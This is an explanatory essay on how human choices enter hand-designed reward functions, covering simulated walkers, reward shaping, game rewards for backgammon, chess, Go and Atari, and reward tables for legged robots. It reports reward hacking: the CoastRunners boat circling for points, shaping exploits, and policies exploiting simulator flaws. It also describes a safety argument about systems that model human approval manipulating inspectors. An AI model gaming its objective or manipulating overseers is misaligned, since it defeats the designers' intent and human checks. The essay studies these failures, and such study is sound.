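# What Hand-Designed Reward Functions Carry from People to Agents Trained in Simulation

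## What a reward function is and where human judgment enters it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, takes an action and receives a number, its reward. The reward function is the rule that produces this number, and training adjusts the agent so that the expected sum of its rewards grows. For robots and games the trials usually run in a simulator, a program that uses the laws of motion or the rules of a game to compute what happens after each action. *Learning-based legged locomotion; state of the art and future perspectives* (Ha, Lee and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on walking robots, reports nearly a million simulated steps per second for one widely used simulator. At that speed an agent can practise for the equivalent of years in an afternoon, without any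 contact with a person.

Someone still has to write the reward function, but often it is not the person who runs the training. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most research reports results on established benchmarks, which come with a reward function. Researchers who use these benchmarks adopt the judgments of whoever wrote that function.

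People often describe systems that train without human data as learning from scratch, and some AI safety researchers see an advantage in AI that learns little about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argue that once a system has a model of human approval, approval becomes weaker evidence that its work is good. For example, if a system that designs a city's transit network has learned what people approve of, its plan may look good to inspectors because it matches what they approve of, rather than because it is a good plan. A system without such a model allows a more independent audit and would be less able to manipulate people if a bug led it to try. They suggest that an AI is significantly less likely to develop human models if it trains in a procedurally generated virtual environment (one that a program builds by rule) than if it trains on human text and video.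 They also concede that seemingly independent tasks leak a little information about the human motives behind them. Such a leak can occur through the reward function, though a penalty on motor power gives an agent nothing close to a psychological model of the engineer who chose it.

### A walker with two terms

Take a simulated walker, a two-legged body with motors at its joints. Training produces a policy, the controller that maps what the agent observes (joint angles, the tilt of the torso) to what it does (commands to the motors). The designer pays for speed and charges for effort:

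reward per step = v − c × P

Here v is forward speed in metres per second and P is the mechanical power of the motors in watts. Each measured quantity forms a reward term, and the constant that multiplies it is the term's weight, which is 1 for speed and −c for power. Ha and colleagues describe a weighted sum like this as the common form for legged robots, although some researchers multiply terms together.

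A walker can earn a high reward on one step by lunging forward and then fall, so training aims to maximize the return, the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one attempt from start to finish. Most methods also discount future rewards, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a constant a little below 1. With γ = 0.99, a steady reward of r per step adds up to r/(1 − γ), or 100r, which is also what the undiscounted sum would average if every step had a one per cent chance of being the last. The designer's choice of γ therefore sets the walker's horizon, which here is about two seconds at 50 decisions a second, a typical rate for such controllers.

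Suppose the body can do three things. The speeds and powers below are invented, and the last three columns give the reward per step for three choices of c.

| Behaviour | Speed (m/s) | Power (W) | c = 0.002 | c = 0.007 | c = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Walking | 1 | 100 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.0 |
| Running | 3 | 500 | 2.0 | −0.5 | −7.0 |

The best policy runs in the first case, walks in the second and stands still in the third, even though the body and physics are the same in all three.

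The weights are easiest to read as an implied exchange rate, the amount of one quantity that offsets a unit of another in the reward. Here the rate is 1/c, so one extra metre per second offsets 500 watts in the first case, about 143 in the second and 50 in the third. Walking takes 100 watts for its first metre per second, and running takes a further 200 watts for each metre per second beyond that. Running therefore earns the most reward if the designer's rate is above 200, walking if it is between 100 and 200, and standing still if it is below 100. The gait depends on both the rate the designer chose and the mechanics of the body.

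Only the ratio of the weights matters for the ranking. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, note that a positive linear transformation of the reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so doubling both weights does not change it. Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping*, add that this holds for learning methods without regularisation. Some methods add a bonus for varied behaviour, which acts as another weighted term, so the overall scale of the reward matters again.

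Return gives every policy a number, and numbers have an order. A reward function therefore ranks all the things the body could possibly do, hopping and crawling and somersaults included, and not only the handful its author had in mind. A designer who sets c = 0.007 to keep the motors cool has also declared that standing still is better than running. She may never have considered the comparison. (Whether a number per step can express every preference a person might hold is a separate question.)

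### Five choices

Writing the walker's rule took more decisions than choosing its one apparently free number. For each term, a designer picks a quantity to measure, a target for it, a curve that turns the measurement into reward, and a weight. The designer also decides when an episode ends. Ha and colleagues write that there are no general rules for defining the components, and engineers tune the weights by hand.

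The choice of quantity often involves human judgment, even though it looks technical. "Effort" might mean joint torque, joint acceleration, or mechanical power, which is torque times joint speed, and the survey lists all three among the usual ingredients. A walker that holds a deep crouch without moving does no mechanical work, so a penalty on power does not discourage the crouch, but a penalty on torque does. A designer who picks torque therefore favours straighter legs, perhaps without having considered posture.

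The next choice is the target. The toy rule has no target for speed, so faster is always better if the penalty on power is small enough. Robot engineers more often reward matching a commanded speed, so if the command is 2 metres per second, running at 3 is penalized as much as walking at 1. Many targets are easy to overlook because they are zero. Typical rewards for four-legged robots penalize the body's vertical speed, its rolling and pitching, and its tilt away from upright. Together, these penalties describe a level body that does not bob.

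The curve sets how much reward an agent loses for a given error. A common choice is exp(−k × e²), where e is the error and k a constant. With k = 4 and the error in metres per second, a perfect match earns 1, an error of 0.5 earns 0.37 and an error of 1 earns 0.02. Beyond that the curve is nearly flat, so a walker that is off by 1 and a walker that is off by 2 receive almost the same reward, and neither gains much from a small improvement. Engineers like such bounded curves because they keep training stable, but a designer who chooses one for that reason also gets a reward that barely distinguishes between large errors, even if the designer cares about the difference.

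Weights set the exchange rate between terms, as in the table, but when a term is curved the rate changes from point to point. Suppose the speed term is the curve just described and the power penalty is 0.005 per watt. Dividing the slope of the curve by the weight on power gives the number of extra watts that would cancel the reward gained per metre per second of improvement. This is about 154 watts at an error of 0.1, 294 at an error of 0.5, and only 29 at an error of 1. A reader therefore learns little from a weight in a table of rewards without also knowing the curve.

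Suppose that a fall ends the episode. Falling then changes the total reward, although the rule has no term for it. At c = 0.007 the walker earns 0.3 a step, or 30 in discounted total if it never falls. If it falls after 50 steps, it collects just under 12, about 18 less. Now take c = 0.02, and suppose the body needs 20 watts of small corrections to stay upright. The walker loses 0.4 a step by standing and more by walking, so the best policy is to fall immediately and stop the losses. Rewards can also encourage the agent to prolong an episode. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns that bonuses repeated at every step can favour longer episodes and delay the ending that the designer wanted.

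### Three jobs a term can do

The reward for speed is a task term, which rewards the job itself, and it records something its author values. Style terms concern how the agent does the job. Engineers include many of them for reasons that have little to do with taste, so not every term records something its author values.

In their survey, Ha and colleagues describe how rewarding only forward motion on the humanoid body of MuJoCo, a popular physics simulator, often yields a policy that flips its joints back and forth at high frequency and glides along. This works in the simulator but not on real motors. To get a policy that works on hardware, engineers penalise joint acceleration to reduce jitter, reward the time each foot spends in the air to discourage dragging, and penalise hard foot impacts to discourage stomping. Ha and colleagues call balancing these terms against the task laborious.

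A third use of a reward term is to make learning easier. A walker that always falls within half a second gets almost no information about what a good stride would be, but a bonus for partial progress lets it improve gradually. Researchers call this shaping, which means adding reward only to help the agent learn.

A reward function is hard to interpret from outside because one term can serve any of these purposes. A penalty on power use may express a wish to save energy, protect a gearbox, or steer training away from wild flailing in the first hour. In the first case it reflects a goal, in the second a fact about motors combined with a view of how much wear is acceptable, and in the third a hunch about how a beginner learns to walk. The weight is the same number in each case, so identifying the purpose requires the author's explanation or an experiment that removes the term.

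### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

Shaping is the job most likely to go wrong, since an agent can collect a bonus for progress without ever finishing. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on the 1999 paper, gives a toy example in which a bicycle moves along four positions in a row, with a goal after the last. Each move gives a reward of -1, except the move into the goal, which gives 100. The designer then adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A step forward now gives 2 and a step back gives -1, so a bicycle that shuttles back and forth gains 1 per round trip. With no discount and no time limit, this gives a higher total reward than reaching the goal. The slides also quote Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, who in 1998 rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The bicycle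 circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

The repair is to take back on the way out what the designer paid on the way in. Give the four positions the values 0, 3, 6 and 9 and add the difference at every move. The round trip now nets −2, exactly as it did before anyone added a bonus. Ng and colleagues put this in general form. Let Φ, the potential, be any function that assigns a number to each state, and let the extra reward for a move from state s to the next state s′ be

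F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy is then the same with F as without it. The formula adds a state's potential when the agent arrives there and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The factor γ offsets the one step of discounting between the two, so they cancel. Over a whole episode, the only terms left are the potential of the last state, which the designer sets to zero, and minus the potential of the first, which no action can change. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that this preserves the order of all policies, not just which one is best.

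Ng and colleagues also proved that, without knowing more about the task, a designer cannot be sure that any other kind of added reward will leave the best policy unchanged. A penalty on power use depends on what the motors do and not only on where the body is, so no potential can reproduce it. It therefore encodes a preference, whatever its author intended.

A potential gives the agent the designer's hunch as a first guess, which experience can overwrite. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a learner shaped by a potential makes the same updates as an unshaped learner that starts with the potential added to its estimates of how good each action is.

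But training is finite, and a first guess can do a lot of damage before experience corrects it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such theorems show that shaping leaves the solution unchanged, not that it helps. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, measured this gap on small grid mazes, with an agent that sees only the few squares around it. In one maze, a line of lava with a single opening separates the start from the goal. A potential based on the shortest walkable path sped up learning there. A potential based on straight-line distance gave no detectable benefit, and 53% of early training episodes with it ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping.

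The deaths follow from the formula. The potentials are negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, where they must be zero, and stepping into lava ends the episode. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earned a shaping reward of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Both routes collect the same total shaping reward over the whole episode, so lava is never optimal, but an agent in its first hours of training has not yet learned that.

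Results were far worse without the cancellation. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar rewarded every approach without penalizing retreat, the agents went round in loops and none of 20 runs learned the task. Even the exact formula did not always work. In an easier maze, with the smallest field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the shortest-path potential never learned, while all 10 runs without shaping did. The likely cause seemed to be a small bonus that the formula gives for standing far from the goal, but 2 of 10 runs still failed after they reversed its sign. They leave the cause open, and with ten runs per condition the failure rate is uncertain.

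## Wins, draws and points as rewards, 1992 to 2017

Games appealed to early researchers partly because they seemed to come with a ready-made reward. Someone training an agent to walk has to decide what counts as good walking, but the rules of backgammon or chess determine who has won. Tesauro (1995), in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, called the performance measures of such games "clear-cut and well defined". His program TD-Gammon, which played top experts at the 1992 World Cup of Backgammon, learned by playing against itself. He thought it an advantage that "human biases or prejudices" did not hinder it. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, made much the same claim for AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that reached superhuman strength in chess, shogi (Japanese chess)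 and Go with no knowledge of the games except their rules.

As claims about strategy, these hold up fairly well. For 30 years backgammon experts had answered certain opening rolls by "slotting", which leaves a checker exposed in the hope of building a strong position. TD-Gammon's analysis favoured a different move, some top players tried it, and by 1995 slotting had virtually disappeared from tournaments. A program trained to copy experts would probably have gone on slotting. (TD-Gammon did not do entirely without human help, since its strongest versions used input features that Tesauro had designed by hand for an earlier program.)

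The rules of a game determine only the result, but a learning program needs a number for each result. People chose those numbers, including how much a big win was worth compared with a small one and how much less a draw was worth than a win. Their choices changed how the programs played.

### Stakes in backgammon

Backgammon players valued some wins more than others long before computers, because they often play for money. A plain win earns the stake. A gammon, in which the loser has taken no checkers off the board, earns double, and a rarer win called a backgammon earns triple. Tesauro's network estimated the chances of four outcomes, a plain win or a gammon for either side. He left out the triple win because it almost never happens. The program chose the move with the highest expected payoff, which players call equity.

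Suppose a cautious backgammon move leads to a plain win 70% of the time, while a bold move leads to a win 60% of the time and half of those wins are gammons. All losses are plain. A plain result counts for one point and a gammon for two, so the cautious move is worth 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 points on average, and the bold move is worth 0.30 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 − 0.40 = 0.50. A program that maximizes its average points plays the bold move, while one that maximizes only its chance of winning plays the cautious move.

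TD-Gammon's reward counted a gammon as two plain wins, as gamblers do. Human players know that this value stops applying in some situations. For example, in a match to a fixed number of points, a player who needs one more point gains nothing extra from a gammon and should play cautiously. TD-Gammon's reward depended on the result of a single game, so it did not account for the match score.

It also left out the doubling cube, which lets a player offer to double the stakes during a game. Tesauro added the cube after training by feeding the program's equity estimates into a formula from the 1970s. Bill Robertie, a former world champion who played the program many times, counted minor errors with the cube among its few remaining weaknesses.

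### What a draw is worth

AlphaZero received a reward only at the end of a game: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Silver and colleagues describe this as scoring the final position according to the rules. The rules of chess define a draw, but a reward of 0 also reflects a judgment that a draw is exactly halfway between a win and a loss, as in tournaments that give each player half a point.

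The effect is easiest to see when an opponent offers a draw. Suppose that playing on leads to a win with probability p and otherwise to a loss. Its average value is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. If a draw is worth d, the player should decline when 2p − 1 is greater than d, which means when

p > (1 + d)/2

On AlphaZero's scale, a win is worth 1, a loss −1 and a draw d. A player should decline a draw if their chance of winning by playing on is above a threshold, which is 50% when d = 0. Football leagues give three points for a win, one for a draw and none for a loss, which is equivalent to d = −1/3 and lowers the threshold to 33%. A player with a 40% chance of winning and a 60% chance of losing should therefore accept a draw when d = 0 but decline it under football scoring.

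In a real game, playing on may also end in a draw. Allowing for that, the player should decline a draw if the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing is greater than (1 + d)/(1 − d). This threshold is 1 when a draw is worth half a win and 1/2 under football scoring. In a position with a 25% chance of winning, 40% of losing and 35% of drawing, playing on is worth 0.425 if a win is 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0, so the sure draw is better. Under football scoring, playing on is worth 1.10 points against 1 for the draw, so the player should play on even though she is more likely to lose than to win.

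Scoring a draw as zero is also convenient for the algorithm. AlphaZero uses one network for both sides, and a position worth v to one player is worth −v to the other. If a draw gives both players a negative reward, their values no longer cancel and the programmer has to track them separately. A designer may therefore score a draw halfway between a win and a loss for convenience, regardless of how much people enjoy draws. *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero* (2020), which explored alternative rules for chess, kept the same three numbers for a win, a draw and a loss.

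*On Monte-Carlo tree search for deterministic games with alternate moves* (2017) considers a search method that scores a draw the same as a loss, which is d = −1 in the formula above and gives a threshold of zero. A program using this method looks for a winning move but stops trying to save the game once it estimates that it cannot win, because a draw would not raise its score. The paper suggests running the estimate twice, counting draws as wins for one player and then for the other.

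### Winning by half a point

Go has a natural margin of victory because each player counts points at the end. The second player receives compensation, typically 7.5 points, and the half point rules out a tie. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaGo Zero maximised the chance of winning, so a win by half a point earned the same reward as a win by 50.

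Some of the resulting caution is sensible. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, notes that strong human players also prefer simple moves when ahead and seek complications when behind. But a reward that ignores the margin also gives a program no reason to avoid throwing points away once the win is safe. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) shows the same effect in Hex, a game in which players race to connect two sides of a board. In one position AlphaZero valued every available move above 0.99. With nothing to separate them, it often chose moves that needlessly prolonged the game.

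*SAI* (2019) measured this slackness in Go by comparing Leela Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaGo Zero, with SAI, a program that can aim for a high score. Two strong amateurs scored 40 games and looked for suboptimal moves by the winner. Leela Zero won by 6.3 points on average and SAI by 16.0. The amateurs found no suboptimal moves in 55% of Leela Zero's wins, compared with 90% of SAI's. The sample is small, and only 32 games had scores that both amateurs trusted, but the gap in those games was about the same. Leela Zero still won more games overall, so it was the better player by its own reward.

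Slack moves can occasionally let a lead slip away and change the result, as Schmidt, Moran and colleagues report in *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019). The reward also leads to poor play when a program is losing. In *Wishful Thinking*, the Go software author Anders Kierulf describes how AlphaGo lost the fourth game against Lee. When its chance of winning dropped, it began to make threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost it points or future opportunities. A human player in that position would usually keep the score close and wait for a mistake, but a close score has no value in itself to a program that values all losses equally.

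*SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) explains why rewarding the margin of victory instead of the result would weaken play. Suppose one move wins by half a point 95% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of 0.45. Another move wins by 60 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 10, for an average of 11. A program that maximises the average margin picks the second move and loses most of its games. *Score vs. Winrate in Score-Based Games* (2022) records a folk belief among researchers that training on the score instead of the result does not work.

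Wu's open-source program KataGo combines the two. If x is the final margin in points and b is the width of the board, it maximises the expected value of

sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀)/b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The second rises with the margin but flattens far from x₀, so KataGo gains little by gambling on an unlikely large win. Before each move, the program resets x₀ to the final score its network currently predicts. Without this step, an extra point would be worth less than a fifth as much to a player 40 points ahead on a full-size board as to a player in an even game, and some of the slack play would return.

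The constant c sets the weight of points relative to winning. On a 19 × 19 board with c = 0.5, one more point near the expected score adds about 0.017 to the reward. A win and a loss differ by 2, so one percentage point of winning chance adds 0.02. KataGo should therefore give up about 0.8 percentage points of winning chance for one extra point. Suppose a safe move wins 99% of the time by about 1 point and a sharper one wins 97% of the time by about 20. AlphaGo's reward favours the safe move, but KataGo's favours the sharper one because 19 points around the expected score are worth about 15 percentage points of winning chance.

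Wu's stated reason for the score term is "to improve use for human game analysis and handicap game play". A person who reviews a game with KataGo wants to know that a move wasted three points even if it didn't endanger the win. In a handicap game the stronger player starts far behind, and the chance of winning hardly differs from one move to another. The term therefore helps the people who use the program more than it helps the program win. Wu set c to 0.5 and lowered it to 0.4 after two days of training. Schmidt and colleagues call the curve ad hoc and hand-tuned, but say it works well in practice.

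They tried to remove the constant. Their method only needs a ranking of outcomes, for example a quick win above a slow win and a slow loss above a quick one. The reward for a game is the fraction of recent training games that had a worse outcome. They tested it on a toy game in which two chess kings race past each other to the far end of a narrow board. Agents that learned from wins, draws and losses alone took a long time to stop delaying until the game timed out, and they never learned to resist as long as possible when losing. Agents with the ranking started slowly, since at first they had no past games to compare with, and then learned to play well without any hand-set numbers. The designer still has to supply the ranking, and if the step from loss to win should count for more than the step from a slow win to a quick one, the method needs an extra constant to set that exchange rate.

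### Points on Atari

Video games give rewards more often than board games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained neural networks at DeepMind to play seven Atari 2600 games from the pixels on the screen. The reward at each step was the change in the game's score. The network learned from the video, the score, the signal that a game had ended and the list of possible actions, "just as a human player would". But human players usually recognise a ghost or a racetrack and have some idea what to do about it, and arcade designers set the points for people who already had that knowledge.

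The scores also differ greatly in size, with high scores ranging from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball, according to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023). Mnih and colleagues wanted to use the same training settings for every game, so during training they replaced every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1. They acknowledged that this could hurt performance, because the agent could no longer tell large rewards from small ones. DeepMind's better-known 2015 version also clipped rewards, to the range from −1 to 1. Rewards of 1 and 1,000 look the same to such an agent, as *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) notes.

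Clipping rewards can change which behaviour is best. In Ms. Pac-Man, the player eats pellets in a maze and can sometimes eat the ghosts that chase her. van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016) report in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* that a pellet is worth 25 points and a ghost 100 to 1,600. Suppose the agent can spend the same stretch of play in either of two ways (the counts are invented).

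| Behaviour | Pellets eaten | Ghosts eaten | Game score | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clearing the maze | 20 | none | 500 | 20 |
| Hunting ghosts | 4 | two, for 200 and 400 points | 700 | 6 |

The game's designers made the second ghost worth 16 pellets. After clipping it is worth one, and the best policy clears the maze.

Van Hasselt and colleagues observe that clipped rewards encourage the agent to score often, not to score many points. They count this as domain knowledge, because it assumes that frequent scoring is a good guide to high scores in Atari games. They tested the assumption by removing the clipping and automatically rescaling the network's learning targets so that it could handle both large and small values. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent trained this way learned to hunt ghosts and scored higher than the agent trained with clipped rewards.

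Training on the true score did not always produce a higher score. In Time Pilot, the unclipped agent learned to shoot a mothership quickly and advance to the next level, which earns many points at once. The clipped agent ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved and ended up with the higher score. One reason, according to van Hasselt and colleagues, is the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to rewards within a dozen or so seconds. With such a short horizon, an agent trained on the real points can collect fewer of them than one trained on a distorted version. The unclipped agent did at least as well as the clipped agent in 32 of 57 games. Across all 57, its median gain was 0.4% and its mean gain was 34%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that clipping is often acceptable for learning robust behaviour, but is not the same as optimising the original score.

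### The boat that did not finish

Even without clipping, this research assumed that a game's score measures what its players are trying to do. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, became a well-known counterexample. It describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people would say the goal is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game gives players points for hitting targets along the route and does not directly reward progress around the course.

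Clark and Amodei write that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing. The trained agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, and it never needed to finish the course. It scored on average 20% higher than human players, and higher than is possible by completing the course normally.

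By the measure the researchers had chosen, the agent was better than people at racing. This makes the case harder to dismiss as a training failure, since more training or a better algorithm would only have made the agent better at circling. Clark and Amodei argued that it is often difficult or infeasible to capture exactly what a designer wants, so researchers use imperfect proxies that are easy to measure. They wrote that this often works well but sometimes leads to undesired or even dangerous actions.

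DeepMind (2020) classified the boat differently, as a case of shaping gone wrong. On this reading, the targets were a bonus meant to help the agent finish, and they changed the best policy because they were not potential-based. The same mechanism led the bicycle to earn more by shuttling back and forth than by reaching its goal. But in OpenAI's account, there was no reward for finishing. The targets were the score, and the researchers assumed that pursuing it would lead the agent to finish. If so, making the bonus potential-based would not have been enough, because the bonus would have cancelled out and left nothing to favour finishing.

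Points like these can work as shaping for human players because the players already have the goal. Someone playing a racing game wants to win the race, and the targets make the route more interesting. An agent that learns only from the points gets the bonus without the goal that the bonus was meant to support. Teams that later trained agents for Dota 2 and Gran Turismo wrote much of what players take for granted into the reward by hand.

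Clark and Amodei proposed other ways to get the missing knowledge from people. An agent could learn from recordings of human players, nearly all of whom try to finish the course, or people could rate its attempts. They thought a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. The agent could also train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward that favours finishing, because races usually reward it. They doubted that this last method would always be safe, since an agent that had played many racing games with a small penalty for leaving the road might wrongly conclude that leaving the road matters little even where the stakes are higher.

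## From forward speed to long reward tables for walking robots, 2015 to 2026

A simulated walker has no game score that can serve as its reward. Early rewards were mostly based on forward speed, plus a bonus for staying upright and a small penalty for effort.

OpenAI Gym, a public collection of test problems that OpenAI released in 2016, gave many researchers a reward of this kind ready-made. Its simulated humanoid has 17 motors and receives, at each step,

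1.25 × v + 5 − 0.1 × Σu² − 0.0000005 × Σf²

Here v is forward speed in metres per second, u stands for the motor commands, and f for the contact forces on the body. The 5 is a survival bonus, which applies until the torso drops below 1 metre or rises above 2 and the episode ends. The contact penalty is capped at 10.

The survival bonus equals the reward for moving forward at 4 metres per second. The penalty for effort is small by comparison. Commands range from −0.4 to 0.4, so full effort on every motor subtracts 0.27 per step, which the body can offset by moving 0.22 metres per second faster. Falling lowers the total reward substantially, but by less than the bonus suggests. With a discount factor of 0.99, standing still forever gives a discounted total of 500. Running at 2 metres per second gives about 7.5 per step, so a body that runs at this speed and falls after 200 steps on average,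 or three seconds, also gets 500.

Gym's locomotion rewards have no term for gait. Siekmann, Godse and colleagues (2020) call them highly underspecified in *Sim-to-Real Learning of All Common Bipedal Gaits via Periodic Reward Composition*. Many movements score well, so a designer who wants a particular one has to keep adjusting the reward until it appears.

### Varied terrain in place of extra terms

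DeepMind tried to avoid such adjustments. In *Emergence of Locomotion Behaviours in Rich Environments*, Heess, TB and colleagues (2017) argued that carefully designed rewards are brittle and that a varied environment could make much of that design unnecessary. On flat ground, many odd movements are about equally fast. Most of them fail on a course with hurdles, gaps and walls, so such a course should favour robust ways of moving. They trained a two-legged walker confined to a plane, a four-legged body and a humanoid on courses that a program generated anew for each attempt. Each body kept the same reward on every course.

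This worked well for the two simpler bodies. The walker learned to jump over hurdles nearly as tall as itself and to crouch under platforms, and the four-legged body learned to turn left and right around walls although it was rewarded only for moving forward. Policies trained on hurdles also tended to perform better on slippery ground, rubble and slopes than policies trained on flat ground.

The rewards were simple, but they still contained opinions. The walker's reward was

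10 × v + 0.5 × n − |h − 1.2| − 0.1 × Σu²

with a further penalty of 10 if the body collapsed. Here n measures how upright the torso is and h is its height above the feet, so someone had decided that the torso should ride 1.2 metres up. The preference was faint, since an error of 10 centimetres cost only as much as 1 centimetre per second of speed. Heess and colleagues say that they adapted these rewards from earlier work and did not tune them carefully.

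The humanoid received 1 for each metre per second up to a limit of about 4, small charges for effort and for straying from the middle of the track, and a survival bonus of 0.02. Relative to speed, that bonus is 200 times smaller than Gym's. (Falling still ends the episode and forfeits all later reward, so the difference in behaviour is much smaller than the difference in the numbers.)

With 21 motors, the humanoid had many ways to earn nearly the same reward. Runs that differed only in their random starting points produced quite different gaits, some of them "entertaining but visually unsatisfactory". DeepMind's video shows humanoids running with their arms held up or windmilling. The reward does little to discourage this. If motor commands run from −1 to 1, using a shoulder motor at full power lowers the reward by 0.02, as much as losing 2 centimetres per second of forward speed. Some of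 the odd gaits also scored lower, which suggests that learning had got stuck. Others scored no lower, so the reward did not distinguish them from gaits that people like. Heess and colleagues obtained several good-looking agents for each terrain, but a person had to pick them out. They do not claim that varied terrain is sufficient.

### Why real robots needed more terms

A gait that only looks ugly in a video can break a real robot's motors. In *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions*, Escontrela, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced style terms with a reward learned from recordings of a dog. They first tested what happens without style terms by training a simulated Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot, with a reward only for matching commanded speeds and turning rates. The policy learned to move by vibrating its feet against the ground.

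The vibrating policy followed speed commands closely, averaging 0.42, 0.82, 1.22 and 1.61 metres per second for commands of 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6. A policy with thirteen additional style terms averaged 0.41, 0.88, 1.28 and 1.67, so it was less accurate at every speed except the lowest. The vibrating policy used much more energy, though. Its cost of transport, which is power divided by the product of weight and speed, was 14.0 at the lowest speed and 5.2 at the highest, compared with 1.5 and 1.4 for the policy with style terms. Escontrela and colleagues judged the vibrating policy too violent to try on the real robot and evaluated it only in simulation.

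Such a policy exploits the simulator's errors. Ha and colleagues describe how early simulators modelled contact with springs and dampers, which let feet sink into the ground unless the simulation used very small time steps, which made it slow. Newer simulators use rigid contact, which is faster but still an idealisation. Simple models also leave out parts of real legs, such as the gearbox and the force sensors behind it, which large impacts can damage.

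Engineers can correct the simulator or add reward terms that keep the policy away from the parts of it they do not trust. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues did both for ANYmal, a dog-sized, 32-kilogram robot. They moved the real robot's legs for less than four minutes, recorded over a million samples from its motors and trained a small network to predict the torque each motor would actually produce. Policies trained with the same reward terms and an otherwise identical procedure, but with idealised motors, shook the real robot's limbs violently and fell before completing a step.

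Their reward still needed eight terms. Two track the commanded speed and turning rate, and the other six penalize torque, joint speed, low foot swings, sliding feet, a tilted body and abrupt changes in torque. The last penalty partly compensates for a flaw in their simulator. The motor network's input covers only the last few hundredths of a second in coarse steps, so the network can miss very fast vibrations, and the penalty keeps the policy from producing them.

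The weights were hard to balance. Low penalties on torque and joint speed produced unnatural motion, and high ones made the robot stand still, because standing was already a decent solution. Hwangbo and colleagues therefore multiplied every penalty except those for tracking commands by a factor that starts at 0.3 and approaches 1. Each training round replaces the factor k with k^0.997, so it reaches about 0.61 after 300 rounds and 0.94 after 1,000. The robot first learns to follow commands, and the penalties for rough motion approach full strength only later.

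The bounded curve for speed tracking had a similar purpose. If the penalty kept growing with the error, an untrained robot would score higher by falling over, which would stop the penalties.

Even the discount factor affected the robot's posture. Policies with a horizon of about two seconds tracked commands almost as well as those with a horizon of nearly six, but stood less naturally. Hwangbo and colleagues explain that a long horizon puts more weight on the torque the robot uses to stand, which favours straighter legs.

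On the same commands, the policy had a lower average speed error than ANYmal's best existing controller (0.143 metres per second against 0.231) and used less power (78 watts against 97). It trotted, as many four-legged animals do, though no reward term specified a trot. A separate high-speed policy reached 1.5 metres per second with an asymmetric gait that the team did not recognise as common in nature. They suspect it is one of several nearly equal solutions.

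They estimate that someone who understands both the task and reinforcement learning needs about two days to design and tune such a reward. The reward for getting up after a fall took a week. Standing up was easy to specify, but concerns such as hard impacts and fast-swinging legs near fragile parts were "not very intuitive to embed in a cost function".

### The table of 2021

Tuning then became much faster. In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) simulated 4,096 robots at once on one graphics processor and trained ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and obstacles in under 20 minutes. Designers who can see the effect of a new reward weight that quickly will try more weights. The team also released its code, and other groups adopted the reward.

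Rudin and colleagues describe nine reward terms. Escontrela and colleagues credit their reward to Rudin and colleagues but list fifteen terms, two for tracking and thirteen for style. The table below gives both sets of weights, with penalties as negative numbers, and groups the terms by whether they serve the task, protect the hardware (motors, joints and gearboxes), guard against what the simulator misses, or shape the look of the gait.

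| Term | Weight, Rudin and colleagues | Weight, Escontrela and colleagues | Protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the commanded velocity | 1 | 1 | Task |
| Matching the commanded turning rate | 0.5 | 0.5 | Task |
| Vertical body speed | −4 | −2 | Task, look |
| Rolling and pitching | −0.05 | −0.05 | Task, look |
| Tilted body | none | −0.01 | Look |
| Joint torque | −0.00002 | −0.00001 | Hardware, look |
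| Joint acceleration | −0.001 (with joint speed) | −0.00000025 | Hardware, simulator, look |
| Change in commands | −0.25 | −0.01 | Simulator, hardware, look |
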